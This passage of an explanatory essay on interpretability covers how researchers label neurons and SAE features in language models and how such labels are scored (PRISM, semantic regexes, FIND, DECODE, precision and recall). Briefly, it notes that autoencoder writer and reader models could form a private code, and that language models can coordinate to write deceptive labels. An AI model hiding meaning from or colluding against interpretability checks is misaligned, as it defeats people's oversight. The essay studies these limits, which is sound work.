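Agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. This comparison is easy because a label like "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from most random text even if it described the neuron inaccurately.

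In the next, harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. If it could repair at most 80% of the total damage, for example, the simulated activations would have repaired about 58% of the total. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

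These results answer the complaint about loose definitions better than the essay did, although they come from the same company and concern one model. Independent support for using neurons comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), who found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of parts as SAE features. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly on neurons. This avoids the errors an SAE introduces, though a sparse set of parts isn't necessarily easy to label.

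Neither paper removes the need to label other kinds of part. Even if every neuron in GPT-2 XL had one clear meaning, all 307,200 neurons would add their vectors to a residual stream with only 1,600 dimensions. With 192 neurons per dimension, many of their directions must overlap, and a person labelling the residual stream would still have to separate them. Attention heads present other problems.

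Balsam expects researchers to end up with several tools. According to Cognitive Revolution, he thinks feed-forward layers are already fairly sparse and tractable, while the residual stream calls for subspaces and attention calls for a method that decomposes the weights. For someone with a limited budget, this suggests starting with neuron poles in the feed-forward layers and turning to learned features where the neurons do not explain the behaviour.

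### Describing a whole activation

Anthropic took a different approach in May 2026 with natural language autoencoders, which describe a whole activation vector in words without first dividing it into parts. Like an SAE, they compress a vector and then rebuild it, but the compressed form is text instead of a list of coefficients.

One model, the writer, receives the vector *v* and produces a text *z*. Another, the reader, sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the vector. If its attempt is $\hat v(z)$, training aims to reduce

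$$\lVert v - \hat v(z) \rVert^2$$

Training doesn't require correct descriptions, because a text counts as good if the reader can recover the vector from it. Words can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as an SAE's coefficients can, so training has to reward the writer for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

Sentences can express relations that a list of features leaves out. On the Dallas prompt, the list might include the labels "Texas" and "capital", but a sentence could specify that the model is about to name the capital of Texas. A sentence could also describe a position on a curve, such as a year, without a separate feature for that position.

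However, the text can be false even when the reconstruction is good. The writer and reader could come to use certain words as a private code, or the writer could add plausible details that the reader ignores. Deleting a detail and checking whether the reconstruction gets worse would reveal some of the ignored details, but a detail can also improve the reconstruction for reasons unrelated to its apparent meaning.

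Each description also covers only one vector. A 1,000-token answer would need 1,000 descriptions for each layer, and the word "neighbourhood" in two of them might not refer to the same direction. An auditor at the bank could learn that the model represented neighbourhoods when it processed one application, but would have no labelled part to look up in the next application, or to switch off to see whether the decision changed.

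## What a short description can and cannot say

Once researchers have chosen a part, they still have to describe its behaviour in a few words. The label can be too broad and cover inputs that don't activate the part, or too narrow and leave out inputs that do.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose a part activates on the word "bank" only in financial text, and a researcher tests several labels on 100 passages. The part activates on the 20 passages that use "bank" in its financial sense, five of which mention a central bank. It doesn't activate on the other 80. Of these, 10 mention a river bank, 20 are about finance but don't contain the word "bank", and 50 are about something else. Four of the finance passages without the word are about central banking ("The Fed raised rates").

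| Label | False alarms | Misses | Predicted activations that occur | Activations predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'bank'" | 10 | 0 | 67% | 100% |
| "finance" | 20 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| "the phrase 'central bank'" | 0 | 15 | 100% | 25% |
| "central banking" | 4 | 15 | 56% | 25% |
| "the word 'bank' in financial text" | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

"Central banking" is too broad and too narrow at once.

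Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) explain in *Semantic Regexes* that some tests penalize labels that are too broad more than labels that are too narrow, or the reverse. A generation test, such as SASC's, uses text written to fit the label, so "the word 'bank'" would lose marks for sentences about rivers, but "the phrase 'central bank'" would do very well. A discrimination test, such as detection, gives the judge model existing passages, so a narrow label loses marks for the passages it misses.

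A detection score is often the average of the judge's accuracy on activating passages and its accuracy on inactive ones. "The phrase 'central bank'" scores (5/20 + 80/80)/2, or 0.63, and "the word 'bank'" scores (20/20 + 70/80)/2, or 0.94. If the researcher had drawn the 80 inactive passages at random from the web, probably none would have mentioned a river bank, and "the word 'bank'" would have scored 1.

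Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example of a label that may be too narrow. Researchers thought a feature meant "God", but it might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even on text with no logical connection to religion.

### Several labels for one part

If the part also activated on knitting patterns, it could have two labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that gives every part five labels. PRISM takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a part's activations, converts each into a vector that represents its meaning, and sorts the vectors into five clusters. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a label for each cluster from its 20 excerpts with the highest activations.

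To score a label, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it. The score, known as AUC, is the probability that one of these texts activates the part more strongly than a random control text does, so 0.5 is chance. Kopf and colleagues scored labels for about 60 parts in each of four models and compared the results with those for single labels from OpenAI (for GPT-2 XL) and from Gur-Arieh and colleagues (for the other three).

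| Parts | Earlier single label | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The last column flatters PRISM, because the best of five attempts will usually beat a single attempt. When Kopf and colleagues gave the GPT-2 XL neurons labels that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, slightly more than OpenAI's real labels. PRISM's 0.85 is well above that, so its labels do contain information about the neurons. But the researchers also ran PRISM with different numbers of clusters:

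| Labels per neuron | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.88 |

A single PRISM label scored 0.75, so about half of the improvement over OpenAI's labels did not come from having several labels. With more clusters, the best label became more precise, but the average label got worse because the method split coherent patterns into fragments. Someone who reads all five labels without knowing which is best is relying on labels of average quality.

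PRISM always makes five clusters for each part, so it cannot count the part's concepts. Instead, it measures how similar the five labels are in meaning. The labels for Gemma's SAE features were the most alike. Those for Llama's neurons were often hardly more alike than labels picked at random, and similarity showed no consistent trend with depth. Seven people labelled the same clusters for eight parts, then rated how similar their own labels were. They mostly agreed with PRISM about which parts had several meanings, but they were given the clusters, so their ratings don't show whether the clusters were right.

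The clusters may sometimes create distinctions that have little to do with what the part responds to. OpenAI listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's labels for it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before certain nouns, all with scores of 0.98 or more. These could be three concepts, or the neuron could respond mainly to the word "a". PRISM groups whole excerpts by meaning, and phrases such as "a dozen" and "a year ago" are common in both statistics and anecdotes, so a neuron that responded mainly to "a" could get a label for each topic in which the word appeared. Grouping activations by what caused them, as CircuitLens does, should be less prone to this problem.

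A later method, *NeuronScope* (2026), also gives a neuron several descriptions, but revises them based on the neuron's activations. On three open models, its descriptions predicted activations better than those from methods that make only one attempt.

### A stricter language for labels

Ordinary phrases can also be ambiguous. "The word 'bank' in financial text" doesn't specify whether "banks" and "banking" count. Boggust and colleagues designed a small formal language, semantic regexes, in which the labeller has to specify this. They based it on patterns they found by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia.

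| Building block | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol bank:]` | exactly "bank" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme bank:]` | "bank", "banks", "banking" |
| Field | `[:field flower:]` | "rose", "daisy" and other flowers |
| Context | `@{:context finance:}([:symbol bank:])` | "bank", but only in financial text |
| Sequence | `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` | a time followed by "p.m." |

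A vertical bar between two patterns means "or", and a question mark makes a pattern optional. The example in the context row is the correct label for the invented part.

GPT-4o mini wrote and judged both the semantic regexes and the ordinary labels for 100 features per layer in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B. The table compares the regexes with the better of two free-text methods, which was based on EleutherAI's method. Clarity is a generation test, while detection and fuzzing are discrimination tests. Faithfulness measures whether the label fits the text the model writes when researchers steer it with the feature.

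| Test | GPT-2, free text | GPT-2, regex | Gemma, free text | Gemma, regex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Faithfulness | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

Boggust and colleagues conclude that regexes are as accurate as natural language, but this overstates their results. The regexes nearly matched free text on clarity but scored lower on every other measure. They may have been slightly too narrow, since such labels would be expected to score well on generation and worse on discrimination. GPT-4o mini, which had learned the notation from a short description and a few examples, may also have misread it at times. The free-text method also used 20 exemplars per feature, while the regex method used only ten. Using the larger GPT-4o did not close the gap.

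The clearer advantages are brevity and consistency. The median regex had 41 characters, compared with 139 for the better free-text method. One feature's free-text label was a sentence about the sequence 54 "indicating a year, time, or numeric reference"; its regex was `[:symbol 54:]`. When the researchers labelled the same feature repeatedly from different samples of exemplars, the regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for shorter free-text labels in OpenAI's style and zero for the longer ones. Paraphrases count as different in this test, so it exaggerates how much free-text labels vary in meaning. But software that looks for duplicate features can match identical labels more easily than paraphrases.

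Regexes also became longer and more abstract in later layers, which suggests that the features there need more complicated descriptions.

Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts labels for 12 GPT-2 features. For each label, the experts wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. Their score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. For nine of the 12 features, people did at least as well with a regex as with a free-text label. One free-text label mentioned "hours in the 'p.m.' format", and a participant took this to mean any time in the evening and left out "p.m.". Everyone who saw the regex for that feature included "p.m." in their phrases.

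The study compared regexes only with the long free-text labels, so a concise English phrase such as "a time followed by 'p.m.'" might have worked just as well. Regexes can also be too short. People given `[:field days of the week:]` wrote "Monday" by itself, which activated the feature only weakly, while people given the longer English label wrote sentences. The label `[:field musician:]`, for a feature that activates on names like Taylor Swift, wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate it too.

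### Concepts without words

A part can have a single clear meaning even if English has no word for it. *polysemanticity is a misnomer* reports neurons in GPT-2 XL for concluding remarks in a sales email and for fears close to science fiction, such as 5G conspiracies. These are easy to recognise and take only a phrase to describe.

A part is harder to label when the labeller lacks the concept it tracks. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of someone who has never heard of entropy studying a part that tracks it. The part activates more when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so the observer concludes that it is polysemantic. Collecting more examples would not help much, because it would only lengthen the list of apparently unrelated cases.

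Some parts may have no short description. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are at most $10{,}000^{10} = 10^{40}$ labels of ten words. But a part that is either on or off for each of 200 passages could have any of $2^{200}$ patterns, or about $10^{60}$, so at most one pattern in $10^{20}$ could have a ten-word label of its own.

This doesn't show that the parts of real networks are indescribable, because training does not choose patterns at random. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people have noticed and named many of the regularities in it. But a network may also use others. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM may be unable to describe complex syntactic structures or algorithms, because it relies on concepts that can be expressed in ordinary language.

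Cammarata's reply is that labellers often miss what a part's inputs have in common. A habit of thinking in nouns could be part of the problem, since "cats and cars" seems arbitrary in a way that "V shape" does not. The instructions for explainer models may encourage this habit. OpenAI's prompt ends with "the main thing this neuron does is find", which almost has to be followed by a noun. PRISM's prompt asks for "overarching concepts" and forbids full sentences. An explainer with these instructions is unlikely to answer that a neuron becomes more active as a list gets longer.

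Some parts plausibly lack a good label only because nobody has thought of it yet. But the same could be said of any unlabelled part, so this doesn't show that every part has a good label.

### What language keeps and loses in the visual cortex

Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, measured how much of a neuron's behaviour survives being put into words. The study concerns the brains of macaque monkeys, so its numbers don't carry over to language models. But it covers one brain area where neuroscientists already have a compact alternative to words. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond roughly according to a Gabor function, a patch of stripes that fades towards its edges:

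$$g = e^{-(x'^2 + \gamma^2 y'^2)/2\sigma^2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x'}{\lambda} + \varphi\right)$$

Here $x'$ and $y'$ are image coordinates rotated by an angle θ, λ is the width of one stripe cycle, φ shifts the stripes sideways, and σ and γ set the size and shape of the patch. "Fine diagonal stripes" is a fair label for such a neuron, but it does not distinguish an angle of 40° from one of 50°. Lad and colleagues call features like these "sub-lexical".

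They studied 438 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4, a later area that responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture. For each neuron, a network trained on recordings from the monkeys (a "digital twin") predicted the response to 1.2 million photographs. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote detailed captions for the 15 photographs with the strongest predicted responses, then condensed them into a short description. For neurons that are normally active enough to be suppressed, it did the same with the 15 weakest.

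An image generator then made new pictures from each description. The descriptions often specified what a neuron responded to, but not where in the picture it should appear, how large or at what angle. The researchers therefore used software to shift, resize and rotate the pictures to get the strongest effect on the neuron, and did the same with random photographs. The table shows how often the best picture produced a response in the top 5% of the neuron's responses to photographs, or in the bottom 5% when the aim was to suppress the neuron.

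| Neurons and effect | Pictures from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, activation | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppression | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, activation | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppression | 56.6% | 23.5% |

Short descriptions clearly captured something that drives most of these neurons. But the test generates pictures from a description and counts only the best one, so a description could pass while leaving out much of what activates the neuron. The result for suppression in V1 may be weak because language is too limited, because the image generator draws fine stripes badly, or because such a neuron can be suppressed in too many ways for one description to cover.

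A second analysis shows more directly what the descriptions leave out. Lad and colleagues measured how similar the activity of each pair of neurons was, then checked whether the same pairs also had similar preferred images, captions and descriptions. The table gives the correlations with similarity in activity.

| What the researchers compared with activity | V4 | V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred images | 0.52 | 0.62 |
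| Detailed captions of those images | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Short descriptions | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| New pictures made from the short descriptions | 0.43 | 0.34 |

In V4, turning images into captions lowered the correlation, but condensing the captions did not lower it further. In V1, condensing them more than halved it. That makes sense if a summary can keep "a glossy, eye-like shape" but not a precise angle. The pictures generated from the descriptions did better than the descriptions themselves. Since the image generator received no other information about the neurons, the descriptions must have contained more than was detected by comparing the texts.

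All these responses are predictions, because Lad and colleagues did not show the new pictures to monkeys. They also kept only neurons whose responses the digital twin predicted well, which excluded about half of those recorded in V4.

### Short enough to read, exact enough to predict

A longer label can remove errors, but each extra word makes it harder to read and to compare with others. The principle of minimum description length gives one way to weigh the two:

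$$\text{total cost} = \text{length of the label} + \text{length of a list of its errors}$$

A label might read "the word 'bank'" or "the word 'bank' in financial text". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each word takes about 13.3 bits to specify, so the longer label takes about 40 more bits. Suppose the shorter label is wrong on ten of 100 passages and the longer one is wrong on none. Specifying which ten takes $\log_2\binom{100}{10}$, or about 44 bits, so the longer label saves only about 4 bits overall. If the shorter label is instead wrong on 100 of 1,000 passages, the list of errors takes about 464 bits, and the longer label saves about 424.

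The right length of a description therefore depends on how much someone wants to predict. An auditor searching hundreds of thousands of labels for neighbourhood names can tolerate some false alarms, but needs labels that are quick to read. Someone who wants to know whether one loan application will activate a particular part needs the exceptions too, and may be better off with a paragraph, a formula or a short program. A catalogue could give each part a short phrase to search by, and add a fuller description for the few parts that turn out to matter.

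## How to tell whether a label is right

A researcher can easily test a single prediction from a label by running any sentence they choose through the network and recording how the part responds. But there are too many possible sentences to try them all, and nobody has a list of correct labels for a real network.

### Artificial parts with known answers

Researchers can test labelling methods on artificial parts, whose correct labels they know because they built the parts. OpenAI's 2023 study had 19 such puzzles, SASC's had 54, and Schwettmann and colleagues built 2,275 functions for FIND. In FIND, the labelling method can only choose inputs, look at the outputs and write a description, because it has no access to a function's inner workings.

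| Type of function | Number | Simple example | Harder example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | the absolute value of *x* | the absolute value of *x* on one interval, noise elsewhere |
| String | 1,000 | "apple" → "elppa" | "apple" → "elppb" |
| Concept | 200 | winter sports | winter sports or plants |
| Relation | 75 | country → capital | country → capital, but "undefined" for Asia |

The harder functions imitate complications found in real networks. Some combine two simpler functions. One string function reverses a word and replaces *a* with *b*. Another function responds to either of two concepts, as a polysemantic neuron might. Among the numeric functions, 15% have random noise added to their outputs and 15% have a corrupted region, where the outputs are random values close to the function's average. For another 15%, the researchers trained a small neural network to approximate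 the formula.

The concept functions run on Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot from 2023. Vicuna receives a word and an instruction to answer 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 if not. If $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities it gives to the two answers, the function's output is

$$f(x) = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

The functions' outputs averaged 0.85 for words that people had associated with the right concept and 0.08 for words from other concepts. But some functions were much less reliable. The hiking function averaged only 0.38 on hiking words, and the lighthouse function averaged 0.49 on lighthouse words. In these cases the official answer is a rather poor label, so a method could score lower for accurately describing what the function does.

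In one test, GPT-4 had to describe a function for road transport. It began with six everyday words, of which only "car" had a high output (0.98), and went on to try other forms of transport:

| bus | motorcycle | scooter | bicycle | train | airplane | boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4 labelled the function as selective for "ground transportation vehicles". This is close, but trains are ground transportation too, and the function's output for "train" was low, so "road" would have been more accurate than "ground". GPT-4 also never tested a word like "motorway" or "traffic", so there was no evidence that the function was only about vehicles.

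### Two ways of scoring a description

FIND asks for code as well as a description for the numeric and string functions. To score the code for a string function, the researchers compare its outputs with the real ones on ten test strings. For a numeric function *f*, the code *g* succeeds if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]} < 0.1$$

where the averages run over values of *x* from −128 to 128.

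Descriptions in words are harder to score. When Schwettmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare descriptions directly, it treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same. So they used what they call a unit test. An evaluator model reads the description and three input-output examples, one from the right function and two from others, and picks the example that fits the description. Each function gets ten such tests, and random guessing would be right a third of the time.

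The evaluator was a version of Vicuna trained for this task. When given the true descriptions, it picked the right example at least 95% of the time, partly because its training data covered the same functions. But its scores for GPT-4's descriptions agreed closely with people's scores (rank correlations of about 0.9).

The table gives GPT-4's success rates. In the last two columns, GPT-4 received ten words chosen by people, two of them related to the function.

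| Functions | Scored by | Agent alone | Given words only | Given words, then experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | code | 33% | | |
| String | code | 23% | | |
| String | unit test | 82% | | |
| Concept | unit test | 56% | 89% | 89% |
| Relation | unit test | 78% | 74% | 92% |

For concepts, the agent struggled most to find any word that produced a high output. It tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders or *The New York Times*. Once it had two related words, further experiments did not raise the score. For relations, the given words helped only when GPT-4 could also run experiments. This suggests that an agent labelling a real network should start from exemplars.

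Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. That figure depends heavily on the scoring method. The agent's descriptions of string functions fail 77% of the time when scored by code and 18% when scored by unit test. The unit test is lenient because a vague description is often enough to rule out two unrelated examples, while in the code test one wrong letter makes an output wrong.

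Even the code test can miss a serious mistake. One numeric function stays near 9.7, drops sharply around *x* = 5.7 and then stays near 0.7. GPT-4 tested every whole number from −50 to 50, and the outputs at 5, 6 and 7 were 8.05, 3.81 and 1.23. It reported that the drop was between −6 and 0, and wrote code to match. The function is flat over so much of the range that the error for this code is only about 0.04, so the code would count as a success even though it puts the only interesting part of the function in the wrong place.

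GPT-4 is an old model, so these success rates are mainly of historical interest. But HyVE's 2026 results on small transformers showed that better models have not solved the problem.

### Why the agents missed exceptions

The instructions for relations warned GPT-4 that the rule might not hold for some inputs. It still failed to find the corrupted region in almost all cases, which the researchers think was probably because it tried too few inputs. If an exception covers a fraction *c* of the inputs, the probability that *n* random inputs all miss it is

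$$(1-c)^n$$

South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so a random sample of ten countries would include no South American ones 53% of the time, and a sample of 30 would include none 15% of the time. Asia has about a quarter of the countries, so a sample of ten would miss it only 6% of the time. But an agent doesn't know at first that the function is about countries, and it may use most of its attempts finding that out.

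The scoring did little to penalise these misses. Only two of the ten unit tests for a corrupted relation came from the corrupted region, and the evaluator could still choose "Peru → undefined" if the alternatives fitted worse. Descriptions of corrupted relations scored slightly higher than descriptions of intact ones. This is a serious weakness for an auditor, who wants to find cases such as a loan model that works normally except in one neighbourhood. If a part of that model assesses income everywhere else, the label "assesses income" would still score highly.

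FIND also can't show how a method handles parts that have no short description, because the researchers started from a short description of each function. They present the benchmark as a test of abilities that are necessary but not sufficient for labelling real networks.

### Exemplars from one kind of text

Exemplars can make a wrong label look right. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues described an **interpretability illusion** in BERT, an early language model. Exemplars from one dataset can suggest a clear meaning that exemplars from another contradict. Feldhus and Kopf also point out that descriptions are limited to the concepts in the data they are based on.

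Suppose a neuron responds to a number followed by a unit of measurement. In a collection of recipes, its exemplars might include "200 g of flour" and "50 ml of milk", and an explainer would probably write "ingredients". In sports reports, they might include "the 400 m final" and "a 90 kg wrestler", and the label might be "athletics". If a collection covers a single subject, the 20 passages that activate the neuron most will have that subject in common.

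Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, recommend testing a label on data that was not used to write it. But new recipes would not expose the problem here, because the label "ingredients" would predict the neuron's activations on them too. The test passages need to come from another kind of source.

Even checking a label on text from several sources may not be enough. One feature in the auditing game's model was active in every conversation with the assistant, but in any collection of ordinary text, however large, it would have seemed to concern a fictional study. Researchers therefore also need to check the label on the kind of input where they plan to rely on it.

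### False alarms, misses and causal effect

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests 300 of GPT-4's most confident labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To look for false alarms, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, and then they put these into sentences. To look for misses, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered them.

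A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled as responding to words related to colour, activated on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

The results are usually given as precision and recall. **Precision** is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the part, and **recall** is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. F1 combines them:

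$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On average, precision was 0.64, recall was 0.50 and F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels contained real information. The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero, so a label that correctly described only the strong activations would have lost marks for missing the weak ones. A false alarm like "Thursday", however, would be an error at any threshold.

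The paper also shows how a label this poor can get a high simulation score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five passages with strong activations and five random ones. The label's mistake can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If 1% of passages do, the probability of that is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

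The label would get a perfect score more than 95% of the time, but half of its predictions would be wrong in a test that used "2000" and "2001" equally often.

A second set of experiments tests whether neurons causally affect the model's output. Given "The year after 2000 is", GPT-2 XL should continue with 2001. The researchers record the activations of some neurons on this sentence and insert them while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should now output 2001 instead of 2024. Similar tasks cover numbers, verb tenses and capital cities.

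Neurons chosen for their labels usually had no more effect than neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of these neurons accounted for 80% of the effect. The model therefore had neurons that carried the information, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

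This doesn't show that every label was wrong, because the labels described which inputs activate a neuron, not how the neuron affects the output. Even without relying on labels, the researchers never found a task where changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way. But using these labels to decide which neurons to edit would mostly have worked no better than picking neurons at random.

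### Scores that barely change when a label gets worse

A useful score should fall when a correct label becomes too broad or too narrow. Recall can stay perfect when the label is too broad, as with "finance" in the earlier "bank" example, and precision can stay perfect when it is too narrow, as with "the phrase 'central bank'". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels for this weakness.

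The two tests use neurons in image and language models, and both start from the list of inputs that fit the correct label. The **missing labels test** randomly removes half of the inputs from the list, to mimic a label that is too narrow. The **extra labels test** doubles the list by adding random inputs, to mimic a label that is too broad. To pass, a score has to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the neurons in each test. Although this threshold is low, 11 of the 18 scores clearly failed and two were borderline.

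The failures happen because most parts are inactive on most inputs. Suppose a part activates on 100 of 100,000 passages. The table shows how several scores change when its label covers only 50 of those 100, and when it covers all 100 plus another 100 that don't activate the part.

| Score | Correct label | Half missing | Twice as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
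| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.9990 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Overlap divided by union | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Accuracy hardly changes because nearly all of the passages neither fit the label nor activate the part. Balanced accuracy, the average that detection scores often use, falls when the label misses half of the activating passages but hardly changes when the label fits 100 extra passages that don't activate the part. A label that is wrong half the time it predicts an activation can therefore get almost as high a detection score as a correct label.

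The last three scores in the table passed both tests, as did cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. But correlation failed on a mixture of top and random passages like OpenAI's. In the example, 25 random passages would include one of the 100 false alarms only about 2.5% of the time.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose meaning is known from the network's design, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, each of which stands for one class. They scored every pairing of neuron and label, then measured how well each score ranked the correct pairings above the rest, where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. Correlation did best, at 0.88, but fell to 0.66 when it was calculated on the mixture of exemplars and random inputs.

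Switching to random passages has a drawback, because correlation needs enough activating inputs to be reliable. For a part that activates once in 100,000 passages, that could mean reading millions. Adding near misses, such as sentences about "2001", requires less text, but someone has to think of them, and a score based on a deliberately chosen sample can't be used to estimate how common the errors are in ordinary text.

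### Accurate labels for a network that has learned nothing

A label can pass all these tests and still describe nothing that the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model then labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

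Random copies of the larger models scored much like the trained versions, but random copies of the smaller models scored lower. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

An SAE feature can have a correct label even when the network's weights are random. Such a network still gives the word "ferry" much the same vector each time it appears, and an SAE can learn a feature for that vector, which would make "the word 'ferry'" a correct label. When the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

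The trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens activated each feature. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A feature that activates only on the token "ferry" has an entropy of zero, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In the random copies, features tended to activate on only one or a few tokens in every layer.

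Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, and they recommend comparing results with those for a random network. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing meaningful in trained models. Entropy is a rough guide at best, since a feature for a single word can be important, while a feature spread over many words can be noise. Causal tests should be more informative, because a random network has no useful behaviour for its features to influence.

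### When explainers agree

If there is no answer key, one could ask several explainers and trust a label when they agree. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this and applies it to 16,384 SAE features from Gemma-2-9b, with labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite).

DECODE splits each label into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and measures how much the three explainers agree. Each explainer's phrases share a total weight of 1. All of a group's weight counts if all three explainers contributed to it, half counts if two did, and none counts if only one did. The agreement score is the sum of the counted weights divided by three. Suppose two explainers write "ferries" and the third writes "ferries; timetables". The "ferries" group has a weight of 1 + 1 + ½, and "timetables" isn't counted because only one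 explainer wrote it, so the score is 2.5/3, or 0.83.

How much this proves depends on how often the explainers agree on a wrong label. Say that the label they are most likely to settle on is right for half the features, and that they agree on it 80% of the time when it is right. If *e* is how often they agree on it when it is wrong, then

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times e}$$

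When the explainers agree, the label is 94% likely to be right if *e* = 5%, but only 57% likely if *e* = 60%. Independent mistakes would seldom coincide, because a label can be wrong in so many ways, but explainers that see the same exemplars can easily make the same mistake. For example, three models that read only passages about ferries will all write "ferries", even if the part also responds to trains.

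DECODE's explainers are different models with somewhat different inputs, which should help. But all the activation data came from Neuronpedia, and Llama was both an explainer and the judge for two of the three scores shown alongside the labels. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may reflect shared biases. They also cite evidence that language models can coordinate to write deceptive labels. If they did, agreement would offer no protection.

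DECODE therefore leaves the decision to people. Three experts each spent about two hours inspecting features and sorting them into five categories, including "well-explained" and "noisy activation" (no coherent pattern in the exemplars). A classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest. This method classed 45% to 51% of the features as well-explained.

That estimate is shaky. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8, and averaged the F1 scores for the five categories. Each expert's decisions scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the three experts' pooled decisions scored 0.62. The classifier, which had sorted nearly all of the features, scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The reference set contained only features that an expert had inspected, so the pooled score is weak evidence about the thousands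 that no expert inspected.

The experts caught problems that the scores had missed. A rule based on automatic scores alone classified 58% of the noisy features in the reference set as well-explained. One expert also noticed that one feature activated on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", while another feature covered "state". Both labels were accurate, but the division between the features was arbitrary, which someone can see only by looking at both.

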